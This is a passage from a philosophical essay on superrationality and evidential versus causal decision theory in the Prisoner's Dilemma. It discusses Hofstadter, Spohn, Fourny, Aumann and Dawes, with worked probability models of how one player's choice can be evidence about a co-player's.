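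Step 2 is plausible if only one choice is rational. Hofstadter defended it by arguing that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, since otherwise its conclusion would be a matter of preference. So rational players agree whenever there is a single rational answer, but there may not always be one. Two drivers who meet on an unmarked road could each rationally keep left or right, and their rationality does not make them pick the same side. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf thought that the dilemma had no rational solution, and that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter objected that Wolf had no right to a "therefore" if there was no rational answer. Wolf could have appealed to dominance, which requires no forecast of the others' choices, but then defection would have been the rational answer for everyone.

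Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but it only concerns what rational players *will* do. To compare cooperating with defecting, a player also has to consider the act a rational player would reject. Suppose defecting is the only rational choice. Then both players defect, by the mirror principle. A player who considers cooperating is considering an irrational act, and a principle about rational players provides no reason to expect the co-player to cooperate too. The principle therefore cannot establish that P(C2|C1) is 1 unless it is still an open question whether cooperating is rational.

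Exact copies avoid this difficulty. A copy in identical surroundings makes the same mistakes as the original, so their choices match whether or not they are rational. A mirroring probability of 1 therefore seems easier to justify by the similarity of two particular players than by their rationality.

A causal decision theorist rejects the move to step 5 even for copies, because a player cannot affect what a replica does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1994 book by the game theorist Ken Binmore rebuts the case for cooperating at length. Hofstadter thought that players should cooperate even if the others' answers were already in sealed envelopes on the desk. A child who writes 49 and then corrects it to 39 changes their mind about what the other children's envelopes contain, without imagining that the answers inside have changed. Similarly, a player who switches from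 defecting to cooperating can revise their forecast of the others' choices without believing that they have influenced anyone. This answers the charge of magical thinking, but a causal decision theorist can accept the revised forecast and still defect.

The comparison with arithmetic is also weak because the children do the sum without considering what anyone else will write, whereas Hofstadter's players work out the answer from the fact that they will agree. A child who would get a prize if everyone wrote 49 has no reason to conclude that 507 divided by 13 is 49. Likewise, the fact that players would be better off if reason recommended cooperating does not show that reason recommends it. Hofstadter's defenders can reply that an act, unlike an answer to a sum, is rational *because* of its prospects, and that cooperating has the better prospects when the players are sure to match. I think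 this is the best reply, but it relies on the evidential rule to calculate the prospects, so the case for cooperating then rests on EDT and not on symmetry alone.

Spohn agrees that the players should cooperate, but he objects that the argument assumes its conclusion, because it includes no theory of rationality that implies cooperating is rational. EDT can supply such a theory, but then the argument won't persuade anyone who rejects EDT. He also observes that mutual defection satisfies the mirror principle just as mutual cooperation does. Defenders can answer that the principle only rules out mismatched choices, and that the players should then cooperate because they prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This answer works as long as a player regards both matched outcomes as possible, but a player whom the dominance argument has already convinced that rational players defect will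 regard only mutual defection as possible.

Spohn also objects that the argument leaves open what causes the choices. He suggests that each player's act results from their beliefs and desires, and that the two players' states of mind may have a common cause. Their choices could then be correlated without either influencing the other. On his account, however, the players are free to break this connection, and if they do, they defect. If one player can break it alone, the choices may not match, so a player cannot be certain of a match merely because the connection exists. His alternative, dependency equilibrium, also applies to asymmetric games, where he finds it hard to see how anyone could use the mirror principle.

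### Mirroring a probability instead of an act

Even in a symmetric game, players can do badly by choosing alike. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers a billion-dollar prize to twenty people who cannot communicate. A person wins by being the only one to send a telegram, and the winner may not share the prize. If all twenty act alike, they send either no telegrams or twenty, so perfect mirroring of acts guarantees that nobody wins.

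The players can do better if they mirror each other's *probability* of acting. Suppose that each privately rolls a die and sends a telegram with probability θ. The chance that exactly one of them does so is

20θ(1 − θ)¹⁹.

The chance that exactly one player sends a telegram is highest when each player's probability of sending one, θ, is 1/20. It is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 0.38, which gives each player a chance of just under 2 per cent of winning the billion. If they tossed coins instead, the chance of a single telegram would be about 1 in 52,000. The players have the same policy, but their acts are independent, so a player who knows that θ is 1/20 learns nothing about the others from sending a telegram.

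Many people objected that a player whose roll comes up bad has no reason to obey the die, since nobody can win without sending a telegram. Hofstadter replied that anyone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. He also imagined a button that automatically rolls the die and acts on the result. The button would solve the problem, but his point about the meaning of "decide" does not give the player a reason to obey. After a bad roll, a player who obeys cannot win. Disobeying also fails if it means that everyone else disobeys too, because all twenty then send telegrams, but it is better than obeying if the others might obey their dice. The case for following the die depends on comparing whole policies before the roll.

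The same distinction matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that two players share a chance θ of cooperating, and that their acts are independent once θ is fixed. With the standard payoffs, each expects

2θ² + 0 × θ(1 − θ) + 3(1 − θ)θ + (1 − θ)² = 1 + θ.

A player who can choose θ, the probability of cooperating, for both players should set it to 1, as in economists' Kantian equilibrium. But for any fixed θ, defecting is better by 1, as it is for any fixed forecast of the co-player. Whether the player should cooperate therefore depends on whether they treat θ as something they are deciding or as a fact about both players.

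Full cooperation is not always the best shared policy. With Hofstadter's payoffs, each player expects 1 + 3θ − θ², which is also highest when θ is 1. But if the temptation payoff in the standard table rises from 3 to 6, each expects 1 + 4θ − 3θ². The best shared policy is then to cooperate with probability 2/3, which gives each player about 2.33, compared with 2 for certain cooperation. In general, full cooperation is the best shared policy only if the reward is at least the average of the temptation and sucker's payoffs.

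If the players share a policy but do not know what it is, their acts are evidence about it. Suppose the policy's probability of cooperating, θ, seems equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Whichever act a player chooses, the co-player then has a 2/3 probability of choosing the same one, which gives the same correlation of 1/3 as Jeffrey's urn. Cooperating has an expected value of 4/3 and defecting 5/3, so a player who applies EDT to single acts defects. A player who applies it to policies, and is certain that the co-player will adopt the same one, sets θ to 1. The results differ because one act of cooperation is only weak evidence of a high θ, whereas choosing the policy determines θ for both players.

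Some of Hofstadter's evidence for mirroring concerns probabilities rather than individual acts. He noted that two distant counties may produce similar election results because similar pressures act on their voters, but individual voters can still differ when the percentages match. Of the first seven friends whose answers he reported, five defected and two cooperated, which is close to the final split of fourteen and six. Yet among all twenty, each defector faced six cooperators and each cooperator faced only five, so cooperators did not meet more cooperation than defectors did.

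One of the friends, Scott Buresh, found that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical, so he expected six or seven cooperators. He worked out that defecting would then earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had not allowed for other people making the same calculation. If Buresh was typical in how he calculated as well as in how he felt, he should have expected no cooperators.

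Mirrored doubts can also undermine cooperation. In a game that Wolf invented, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but a single press leaves everyone who refrained with nothing. If the others decide independently, refraining is worth more than $100 as long as each of them has less than about an 11 per cent chance of pressing. But a player who notices a slight hesitation in themselves, before choosing anything, may take it as evidence that the others are hesitating too, which is a reason to hesitate more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt".

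### Which choices count as the same?

Players who expect others to choose as they do must know which choices count as the same. Howard encountered this problem in a model where the players are computer programs that read each other's code before choosing. A program called MIRROR cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once, for the standard payoffs. Each copy of MIRROR earns 13 points, and each defector earns 9.

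But if a programmer adds a few spaces to MIRROR, the new version and the old one defect against each other. Howard proposes comparing only the subroutines that the programs use for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that are otherwise very different could then cooperate, though the programmer would still have to decide which differences between subroutines matter. The model also differs from the prisoners' story because each program's choice depends causally on the other's code. If a programmer replaces a copy of MIRROR with a defector, the remaining copies defect against the replacement, so even a causal decision theorist could have a reason to enter MIRROR.

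The online essay *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* illustrates the difficulty with two games played by exact copies. In the first, each copy chooses heads or tails, and both win if their choices match. Each can expect the other to make the same choice, so they are certain to win. In the second, they win only if their choices differ. Copies who mirror each other's acts always lose this game, while copies who toss independent coins win half the time. Yet swapping the names of one player's options turns the first game into the second. In standard game theory such a change makes no difference, but it reduces superrational players' chance of winning from certainty to 50% at best.

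The Prisoner's Dilemma is less vulnerable to relabelling than the coin games. It looks the same to both players only if one player's cooperation corresponds to the other's cooperation, so the payoffs show which acts to treat as the same. In the coin games, heads can correspond to either heads or tails without breaking the symmetry. But even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs help only if the players' choices depend on them. For example, two copies that always press the left-hand button will not match if that button means cooperation for one and defection for the other.

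In the discussion of the essay, one participant suggested that the players could use some visible difference between them. For example, if each can see whether they are player 1 or player 2, player 1 can choose heads and player 2 tails. But twins who can see such numbers need not act alike in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. Another participant compared the two games to the problems of reaching agreement and breaking symmetry in distributed computing, which often need different solutions. Identical programs that can communicate and toss independent coins can break the symmetry almost every time. Each tosses n coins and reads the results as a binary number. The program with the smaller number chooses heads, and the other chooses tails. The numbers are equal with probability only 1/2ⁿ. This method also fails if the programs' coins always land alike.

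### Extending the argument to games without symmetry

*Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) states Hofstadter's method formally. It defines the Hofstadter equilibrium of a symmetric game as the best outcome among those in which everyone chooses the same strategy. This definition does not apply when the players have different options or payoffs. Spohn made the same complaint about the mirror principle.

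In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) replaces symmetry with two assumptions. In every possible world, the players are rational, and they correctly predict each other's choices. So if a player had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen that too. To find what such players will do, Fourny works out the highest payoff each player can guarantee, discards every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee, and repeats the procedure with the outcomes that remain. He calls the surviving outcome, if there is one, the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

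In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. Nobody who foresaw a payoff of 0 would rationally cooperate, which rules out both outcomes where only one player cooperates. Cooperating can then lead only to 2 and defecting only to 1. This rules out joint defection too, leaving joint cooperation. The argument does not rely on the players having the same payoffs.

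Fourny applies it to the following game, which is not symmetric.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: Top–Left, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Right. Among these, Top guarantees the row player 6, and Left guarantees the column player 8. Only Top–Left gives both players at least these new amounts. It is better for both players than Bottom–Right, the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. But the row player could get 7 instead of 6 by switching to Bottom if the column player stayed at Left. Fourny's assumptions exclude this, because the column player would have foreseen the switch.

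Fourny distinguishes his theory from both EDT and CDT. Like many causal decision theorists, he relies on statements about what would happen if a player chose differently, but he denies that the co-player's choice would stay the same. Following Jean-Pierre Dupuy, he argues that one event can depend on another in this sense without causal influence, and gives measurements of entangled particles as an example. Causal decision theorists who think that a prisoner in another cell would have acted the same regardless will reject his starting point. Evidential decision theorists do not need it, because once the mismatched outcomes have probability zero, they can recommend cooperating based on the conditional probabilities alone.

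When a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium exists, it is unique, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In symmetric games it coincides with Hofstadter's solution. But some games have none. Fourny reports that about 9 million of 12 million games with three strategies per player had one. For example, suppose that two players each choose A or B, and that both get 1 if they both choose A and 2 if they both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose B gets 4 and the other gets 3. Fourny's procedure eliminates all four outcomes, although under Hofstadter's method both players choose B. Both would do better if they differed, but neither method determines who should choose A.

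The theory excludes random choices and ties between payoffs, so it does not cover the Platonia dilemma or the coin games. It is also hard to extend to players who predict each other well but not perfectly. If a cooperator has a 5 per cent chance of meeting a defector, they may get 0 without having foreseen it, and Fourny's reason for discarding the mismatched outcomes no longer applies. EDT still favours cooperating in this case, since the mirroring probability of 0.95 is above the threshold of 3/4.

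## Whether strategic choices must be treated as independent

EDT can recommend cooperating with a co-player who is likely, but not certain, to make the same choice. Game theorists, however, usually assume that a player's act is no evidence about what the others will do. If they are right, EDT recommends defecting in every Prisoner's Dilemma, as CDT does. Anyone who defends cooperation on evidential grounds therefore needs a reason to reject this assumption.

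### Three kinds of independence

Independence between the players' choices is part of the definition of a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The strategies may be mixed. In a mixed strategy, as *Quantum Game Theory* (2011) describes it, a player picks a probability distribution, observes a random variable with that distribution, and acts on the result. This description implicitly treats the players' random variables as statistically independent, so if one player cooperates with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.7, both cooperate with probability 0.42.

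Game theorists also interpret the probabilities in a Nash equilibrium as the players' expectations about one another. On this interpretation, the claim that two random devices are independent becomes a claim about what the players believe.

Two players' choices can be independent in three senses, and EDT depends only on the third. They are causally independent if neither choice influences the other. They are independent in the world if, over many similar games, cooperators meet other cooperators no more often than defectors do. They are independent in a player's beliefs if the player's probability that the co-player cooperates does not change when the player supposes that they themselves cooperate.

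Choices can be correlated in the world without being correlated in the players' beliefs when they act. *Quantum Game Theory* mentions that two players might both see the price of wheat in the *Wall Street Journal*. If both cooperate when the price has risen and defect when it has fallen, their choices always match. But a player who has read the price already knows what the other will do, so they learn nothing more from their own act. Choices can also be correlated in the players' beliefs but not in the world, as when players act independently on a shared policy that neither of them knows.

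### From causal independence to independent beliefs

In a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, the players' choices are causally independent by definition. Many people infer directly from this that each player should also treat the choices as probabilistically independent. They reason that if my act cannot affect yours, it cannot be evidence about yours, and that anyone who disagrees must believe they can influence the other player by magic.

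Spohn, Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus call this inference a fallacy and say that game theorists have rarely felt a need to justify it. They appeal to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. For example, two students who sit an exam in different rooms may make the same unusual mistake because they had the same teacher. Neither influences the other, but a student who discovers their own mistake has reason to expect that the other made it too.

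A better argument for independence is that, although common causes produce correlations, a player cannot regard their own choice as having such a cause. The argument relies on causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. In the theory that Judea Pearl and others developed, someone who intervenes on a variable sets its value from outside, which removes all the arrows leading into it. A barometer reading is normally evidence about the weather because air pressure affects both, but a person who moves the needle by hand learns nothing about the weather from the new reading. If choosing is an intervention on one's own act, the act has no causes in the player's diagram, so it cannot share a cause with the co-player's act and is evidence only about its own effects.

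In the earlier model, where both players are of the cooperative type or both are of the uncooperative type, a player's own cooperation raises the co-player's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.82, and EDT favours cooperating. If the player instead cooperates by an intervention, the two types stay equally likely and the probability stays at 0.5. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting is worth 2.

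### A shared past as a common cause

Spohn and his co-authors reply that decision theorists already regard acts as effects of the player's beliefs and desires, which they call the mental set-up. Two players can influence each other's set-ups long before they choose. The prisoners in the original story have committed crimes together for years, and may have formed expectations about each other that they keep when the police separate them. Their shared past is then a common cause of their choices. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (2003), Spohn had already given an account in which agents include their present and future decision situations in their causal picture of the world.

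In the later version, each player has one of several possible set-ups, and rules of rationality determine what a player does given their set-up. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every combination of set-ups. If the players' set-ups are correlated, their acts usually are too.

Spohn and his co-authors note that people also constantly predict one another in ordinary life, imperfectly but better than chance. A game theorist might answer that the only rational way to predict a rational person is to work out what standard game theory recommends, but that answer assumes the theory in dispute.

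The reply shows that causal independence does not imply independent beliefs, but it less clearly defeats the intervention argument. A barometer needle's position normally has causes too, but they do not matter to someone moving the needle by hand. The answer depends on whether a player who is deciding should think of their act as an outcome of their set-up or as something they can set regardless of it. Spohn and his co-authors leave players free to break the link between their set-up and their act.

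Merely having this power need not remove the evidence. Suppose that the player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that the choices match with probability 0.9 when the player's act follows from their set-up. Suppose also that the player has a probability e of breaking the link, in which case they are again equally likely to do either, but the choices match only half the time. The mirroring probability is then

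p = 0.9(1 − e) + 0.5e = 0.9 − 0.4e.

The mirroring probability stays above the threshold of 3/4 as long as e, the player's chance of breaking the link, is below 0.375. A player who thinks this chance is 10 per cent has a mirroring probability of 0.86 and still has an evidential reason to cooperate.

The evidence does disappear if players know that they are breaking the link. A player whose set-up leads to cooperation may consider defecting anyway. The co-player probably has a similar set-up, so the player still expects cooperation with probability 0.9. Defecting is then worth 2.8, and cooperating 1.8. Yet Spohn and his co-authors say that deviating always leaves players worse off. This is true if the deviation is itself a sign that the co-player will deviate, or if the player compares having a cooperative set-up with having an uncooperative one. A causal decision theorist will object that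 a player choosing an act already has a set-up and cannot change it.

The common cause can support the evidential calculation if players see both of their possible acts as products of their set-ups, but not if they regard defecting as a departure from the set-up they know they have.

### One's own choice as part of the state of the world

In traditional decision theory, a person assigns probabilities to states of the world and then freely chooses an act, which is not part of any state. In the model that the game theorist Robert Aumann presented in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), each state instead specifies everything any player might be uncertain about, including what every player does. All players start with the same probabilities for the states, and each then receives information that rules out some states. Players always know their own acts.

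Aumann argues that players in this model still have a choice, even though the true state specifies what they do, because the model describes the game from the point of view of an outside observer who does not know what the players will want to do. Players need this point of view too. To predict the others, a player must consider what they think of her, and they do not know which information she received.

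If the states include acts and a player's information includes their own act, the player seems to be using that act to predict the other players. Aumann replies that the player is really relying "on the substantive information that leads him to make this choice". In one of his examples, a row player chooses top or bottom and a column player chooses left or right. Top–left, top–right and bottom–left each have probability 0.3, and bottom–right has probability 0.1. A row player who chooses top gives left a probability of 0.3/0.6, or 1/2, while one who chooses bottom gives it 0.3/0.4, or 3/4. The two forecasts differ because different information leads to each choice.

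Aumann's test of rationality holds this information fixed. A row player who is going to choose top and wonders whether bottom would be better still gives left a probability of 1/2, whereas EDT evaluates bottom using a probability of 3/4 for left.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this difference changes which act is rational. In the two-type model, a player whose information leads them to cooperate thinks the co-player has a 0.82 chance of cooperating. On Aumann's approach, the player uses this figure to evaluate both acts. Cooperating is then worth 1.64 and defecting 2.64, so a rational player would not have cooperated. Under EDT, the player evaluates defecting using a 0.18 chance that the co-player cooperates, which lowers its value to 1.36, less than that of cooperating.

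Aumann's model therefore allows the choices to be correlated for an observer, but not for a player who is comparing acts. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) traces this to the implicit assumption that a player's conjectures about the others do not depend on that player's own acts. If the conjectures are also never wrong, then the others would keep their strategies if one player changed theirs.

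Aumann proved that players who all pass his test end up in a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from their part if the others keep to theirs. He called equilibrium an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view that people should assign probabilities to everything. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, disputes that claim. The proof seems to need a further assumption, since a player can assign probabilities to everything, including their own acts, and still forecast the other players' choices differently for each act.

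Spohn and his co-authors also object to Aumann's way of treating a player's own act like any other fact. On their account, a player's mental state already implies the choice, so the player does not first observe that state and then decide what to do. They accept that players are aware of their own states but deny that this awareness is ordinary information, of the kind one gets from a weather report. If it were, the act would provide no further evidence.

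### Correlation among the other players

Game theorists are more willing to accept correlation when it is only between other people's choices. Aumann describes a player who knows that two others went to the same business school but does not know what the school teaches. The player may expect the two to act alike, even if they decide separately, without being able to guess how they will act.

Such beliefs can matter a great deal. In a three-player game that Aumann uses, everyone gets 2 if the third player makes a safe choice and the first two coordinate in either of two ways. If the third player knew which way the others would coordinate, he could get 3 by choosing differently, and the others would get nothing. A third player who thinks both ways are equally likely expects only 1.5 from trying this, so he makes the safe choice. No Nash equilibrium of this game, even with mixed strategies,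 gives anyone more than 1.

Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2008), in *Intrinsic correlation in games*, explain how beliefs of this kind can arise without collusion or outside signals. Their description of a game includes what the players believe, what they believe about one another's beliefs, and so on. A player who thinks that two other players' beliefs are correlated can expect those players' choices to be correlated too. This correlation is intrinsic to the game, whereas Aumann (1974) produced correlation by adding signals to the game.

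However, Spohn and his co-authors point out that each player in this theory still regards their own choice as independent of the others'. If Ann, Bob and Carol are playing, Carol may treat Ann's choice as evidence about Bob's, but Ann does not treat her own choice as evidence about Bob's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is only one other player, so intrinsic correlation gives no reason to cooperate.

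Ann and Carol can both be right, because they know different things. *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?* uses a condition that makes this precise. Let a and b be Ann's and Bob's acts, and let s and t be their private states. The condition is

P(a, b | s, t) = P(a | s) × P(b | t).

The acts are independent given both states. If the states are also independent of each other, so are the acts, so any correlation between the acts must come from the states. Carol doesn't know Ann's state, so she can learn something about it from Ann's act, and through it something about Bob. If Ann knows her own state, she already has this evidence before she acts. The condition thus explains why an observer can see a correlation that gives the players no reason to cooperate, but it doesn't establish how well players know their own states when they choose.

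### Independence as an axiom

Fourny (2018), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, argues that theorists may replace the axiom that people choose independently. He starts from a standard summary of rational choice theory, in which people have rational preferences, maximise utility, and act independently on the basis of full and relevant information. The first two assumptions do not imply that people act independently. A person who thinks their decision is correlated with someone else's can still have consistent preferences and choose what seems best. Fourny compares this to geometry, where mathematicians can replace one of Euclid's axioms and get a different but consistent theory.

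This is a good answer to anyone who thinks independence is part of what "rational" means. It does not show when a player has reason to expect dependence, or how much. Fourny's alternative goes to the opposite extreme, since his players assume others predict them perfectly. Spohn and his co-authors regard independence and full dependence as limiting cases, with most real situations in between.

Fourny illustrates his alternative with a baker, Peter, who can give a loaf to a customer, Mary, before she decides whether to pay. Mary would prefer to have the loaf without paying. In standard theory, Peter foresees that she won't pay and keeps the loaf. Fourny's Mary believes that if she were not going to pay, Peter would have foreseen it and not given her the loaf. So she pays, and Peter, who predicts this, gives her the loaf. Fourny observes that many people pay even when nobody would punish them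 for leaving, but they may be honest or care about their reputation, so this is weak evidence that they reason like Mary.

The example also requires more than correlation. Fourny treats "counterfactual" and "statistical" correlation as the same thing, but they differ once Mary has the loaf. She is then certain that Peter gave it to her, so no act of hers can be evidence that he didn't. If she follows EDT and cares only about the loaf and the money, she leaves without paying. To conclude that she pays, Fourny needs the claim that Peter *would* have acted differently if she didn't, which an evidential decision theorist does not have to accept. A prisoner in a separate cell does not yet know what the other prisoner has done, so his act can still be evidence about it.

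### What a joint distribution describes

If players can treat their choices as dependent, the probabilities in their joint distribution cannot be the settings of private random devices. Treutlein makes this point about agents who are too far apart to communicate. If each of them randomises privately, their choices are independent. In a game with two acts each, independence requires that

P(C1, C2) × P(D1, D2) = P(C1, D2) × P(D1, C2).

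In the two-type model, each of the two matched outcomes has a probability of 0.41 and each of the two mismatched outcomes 0.09. If the players randomized independently with known probabilities, the product of the matched probabilities would equal the product of the mismatched ones. The products are about 0.168 and 0.008, so no such randomization could produce this distribution. Treutlein therefore interprets a joint distribution as a description of what the players believe.

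Aumann had already interpreted probabilities in games this way. He found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, each player can know which side they will show, and the probability of 1/2 expresses the other player's ignorance.

A shared random device can correlate choices, but it does not give players an evidential reason to cooperate. Aumann considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 6, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each player gets 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. If both players watch the same coin toss and use it to decide which of them defects, each gets 3 on average, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But after the toss, the player who is supposed to cooperate knows that the other will defect,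 and can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too.

Unlike Spohn's prisoners, Treutlein's agents have no shared past. He attributes the dependence between them to their similar situations and ways of making decisions. He suggests that this dependence may be logical and need no common cause, or that the similarity itself may count as an abstract common cause. The first option gives up Reichenbach's principle as a general rule, and the second extends it to cover a cause with no location in space or time. Either way, each player judges for themselves how similar the other agent is, and their judgments may differ.

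Treutlein admits that his assumption of a single shared belief is too restrictive unless something aligns the players' beliefs, such as repeated interaction or simulations of one another. Aumann defended his assumption that players start with the same probabilities by arguing that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. He also showed that a theory can predict little without this assumption. In one of his zero-sum examples, both players expect to win 3 because they assign different probabilities to the same outcomes.

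## Learning about the co-player from one's own choice

Strangers can learn about each other from their own choices if each is unsure how often people like them cooperate. A player's own cooperation is slight evidence that such people often cooperate, and so that the co-player, who is one of them, will too. A simple model gives the strength of this evidence without assuming that either choice influences the other.

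### A shared but unknown chance of cooperating

Suppose that both players cooperate with the same chance θ, that neither knows θ, and that their choices are independent once θ is fixed. The earlier discussion of shared policies used a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely. A Beta distribution can represent many other states of uncertainty. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density at θ is proportional to

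θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹.

The ratio of a to b determines which way the player's opinion about θ leans, and the sum a + b determines how firm it is. The average value of θ is a/(a + b), which is both the player's act credence x and the unconditional probability that the co-player cooperates.

For a given θ, both players cooperate with probability θ². Averaging over the Beta distribution gives

P(C1, C2) = a(a + 1) / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)].

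Dividing by P(C1), which is a/(a + b), gives

P(C2|C1) = (a + 1) / (a + b + 1).

The probability that the player defects and the co-player cooperates is the average of θ(1 − θ), which is ab / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]. Dividing by P(D1), which is b/(a + b), gives

P(C2|D1) = a / (a + b + 1).

The correlation is the difference between the two:

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1).

In effect, the player starts with a tally of a cooperators and b defectors and adds their own act to it. The chance of a match after defecting is (b + 1)/(a + b + 1), which equals the chance of a match after cooperating only if a = b. In that case x is 1/2, so the model automatically satisfies the constraint on a fixed mirroring probability.

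With the standard payoffs, EDT favours cooperating when ρ exceeds 1/2, so a + b must be less than 1.

| a | b | Act credence (x) | Chance of a match if the player cooperates | Chance of a match if the player defects | ρ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
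| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 1.45 | 2.27 |

The fourth row is the uniform prior, which leads to defection. Some statisticians instead represent ignorance by setting a and b to 1/2, which leaves the player indifferent. Cooperating is better only if the density is concentrated near 0 and 1, as in the first two rows, which means the player thinks it likely that people like them nearly all cooperate or nearly all defect, but isn't sure which.

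For any distribution of θ, not only a Beta distribution, the correlation is the variance of θ divided by x(1 − x). In the earlier two-type model, θ is either 0.9 or 0.1, so its variance is 0.16 and the correlation is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. The player's own act is strong evidence when the possible values of θ are far apart, but it provides none if the player already knows θ.

### What the player learns from other people

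A player who watches other people with the same θ adds their choices to the tally. After n observations the correlation is

ρ = 1 / (a + b + n + 1).

Seeing how other people chose reduces how much a player learns from their own choice, by the same amount whether the others cooperated or defected. The last row of the table describes a player who started with a uniform prior and then saw six people cooperate and two defect. This player is more confident than before that the co-player will cooperate, but learns less from their own choice, and the advantage of defecting has grown from 0.33 to 0.82.

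With the standard payoffs, seeing one other person choose removes the evidential case for cooperating. However small a and b were, the observation raises their sum above 1, which brings ρ below 1/2. The case survives many more observations when mutual cooperation is worth more. With the million-dollar payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares give their psychological twins, ρ need only exceed 1/1000, so a player who began with a uniform prior would become indifferent only after seeing 997 other people choose.

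These calculations assume that the people the player has watched are as similar to the co-player as the player is. A player facing a twin may think that twins share a chance of cooperating that differs from the general population's. The player then learns little about that chance from watching strangers, so the player's own act remains informative about what the twin will do.

### Dawes's defence of judging others by oneself

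Psychologists long regarded this kind of inference as an error. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent!" Those who agreed estimated that about 62 per cent of students would agree, while those who refused estimated about 29 per cent. The researchers called this the false consensus effect, since the two groups could not both be right.

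The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that both groups could still be reasoning well. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates the argument with a bag of red and blue chips. One person draws a blue chip, another draws a red one, and each estimates the proportion of blue chips in the bag. If their estimates should be the same, they have learned nothing from a single draw. By repeating the argument for each further draw, one could conclude that even a sample of 100,000 chips is uninformative.

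Critics objected that people considering their own choices are not random draws from a population. Dawes replied that a student who would revise their estimate after hearing what one other student chose should also revise it after making their own choice, which is no less typical. The 33-point gap between the Stanford groups is also about what a uniform prior would produce, since updating it on one's own choice gives estimates of 67 and 33 per cent for the two groups.

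The chip argument shows that a sample of one should count for something, unless the person already knows the proportion, but it doesn't show how much. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, use the rule that someone who starts with a uniform prior and sees k successes in n observations should expect another success with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). One success in one observation gives 2/3. In a sample of 20, however, changing one response moves the forecast by only 1/22, or about 4.5 percentage points, and Krueger and Clement found that people give their own response far more weight than that. Dawes's defence therefore applies best to people who know little about anyone else. Dawes and Mulford (1996), in *The False Consensus Effect and Overconfidence*, state this condition when they recommend treating one's own response as a single observation "absent other information".

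One of Dawes's examples, in which three people answer two yes-or-no questions, raises another difficulty. One of the three says yes to the first question, and two say yes to the second. If one of the questions is picked at random, someone who knows only that they said yes to it should think it twice as likely to be the second. Their best estimate of the proportion who said yes to it is then 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. If they said no, it is 4/9. These estimates have a smaller average squared error than always guessing 1/2.

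But the proportion includes the person's own answer, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to predict someone else's. If the person said yes to the second question, one of the other two also said yes. If they said yes to the first, neither did. After a yes, the chance that a given other person said yes is therefore 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. After a no, it is 2/3. In this group of three, a person's own answer is evidence that another person's answer is different. In a large group with the same proportions, the chance that another person said yes is also 5/9 after a yes and 4/9 after a no. The inference to a co-player's choice is therefore safer in large groups, although Dawes's colleagues suspected that his result held only in small ones.

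A causal decision theorist can accept everything Dawes says about forecasts and still defect. Dawes thought that expected utility should not depend on how a probability arises, and wrote that "a conditional probability is a conditional probability". EDT and CDT disagree about whether this holds when a player compares acts.

### Social projection theory

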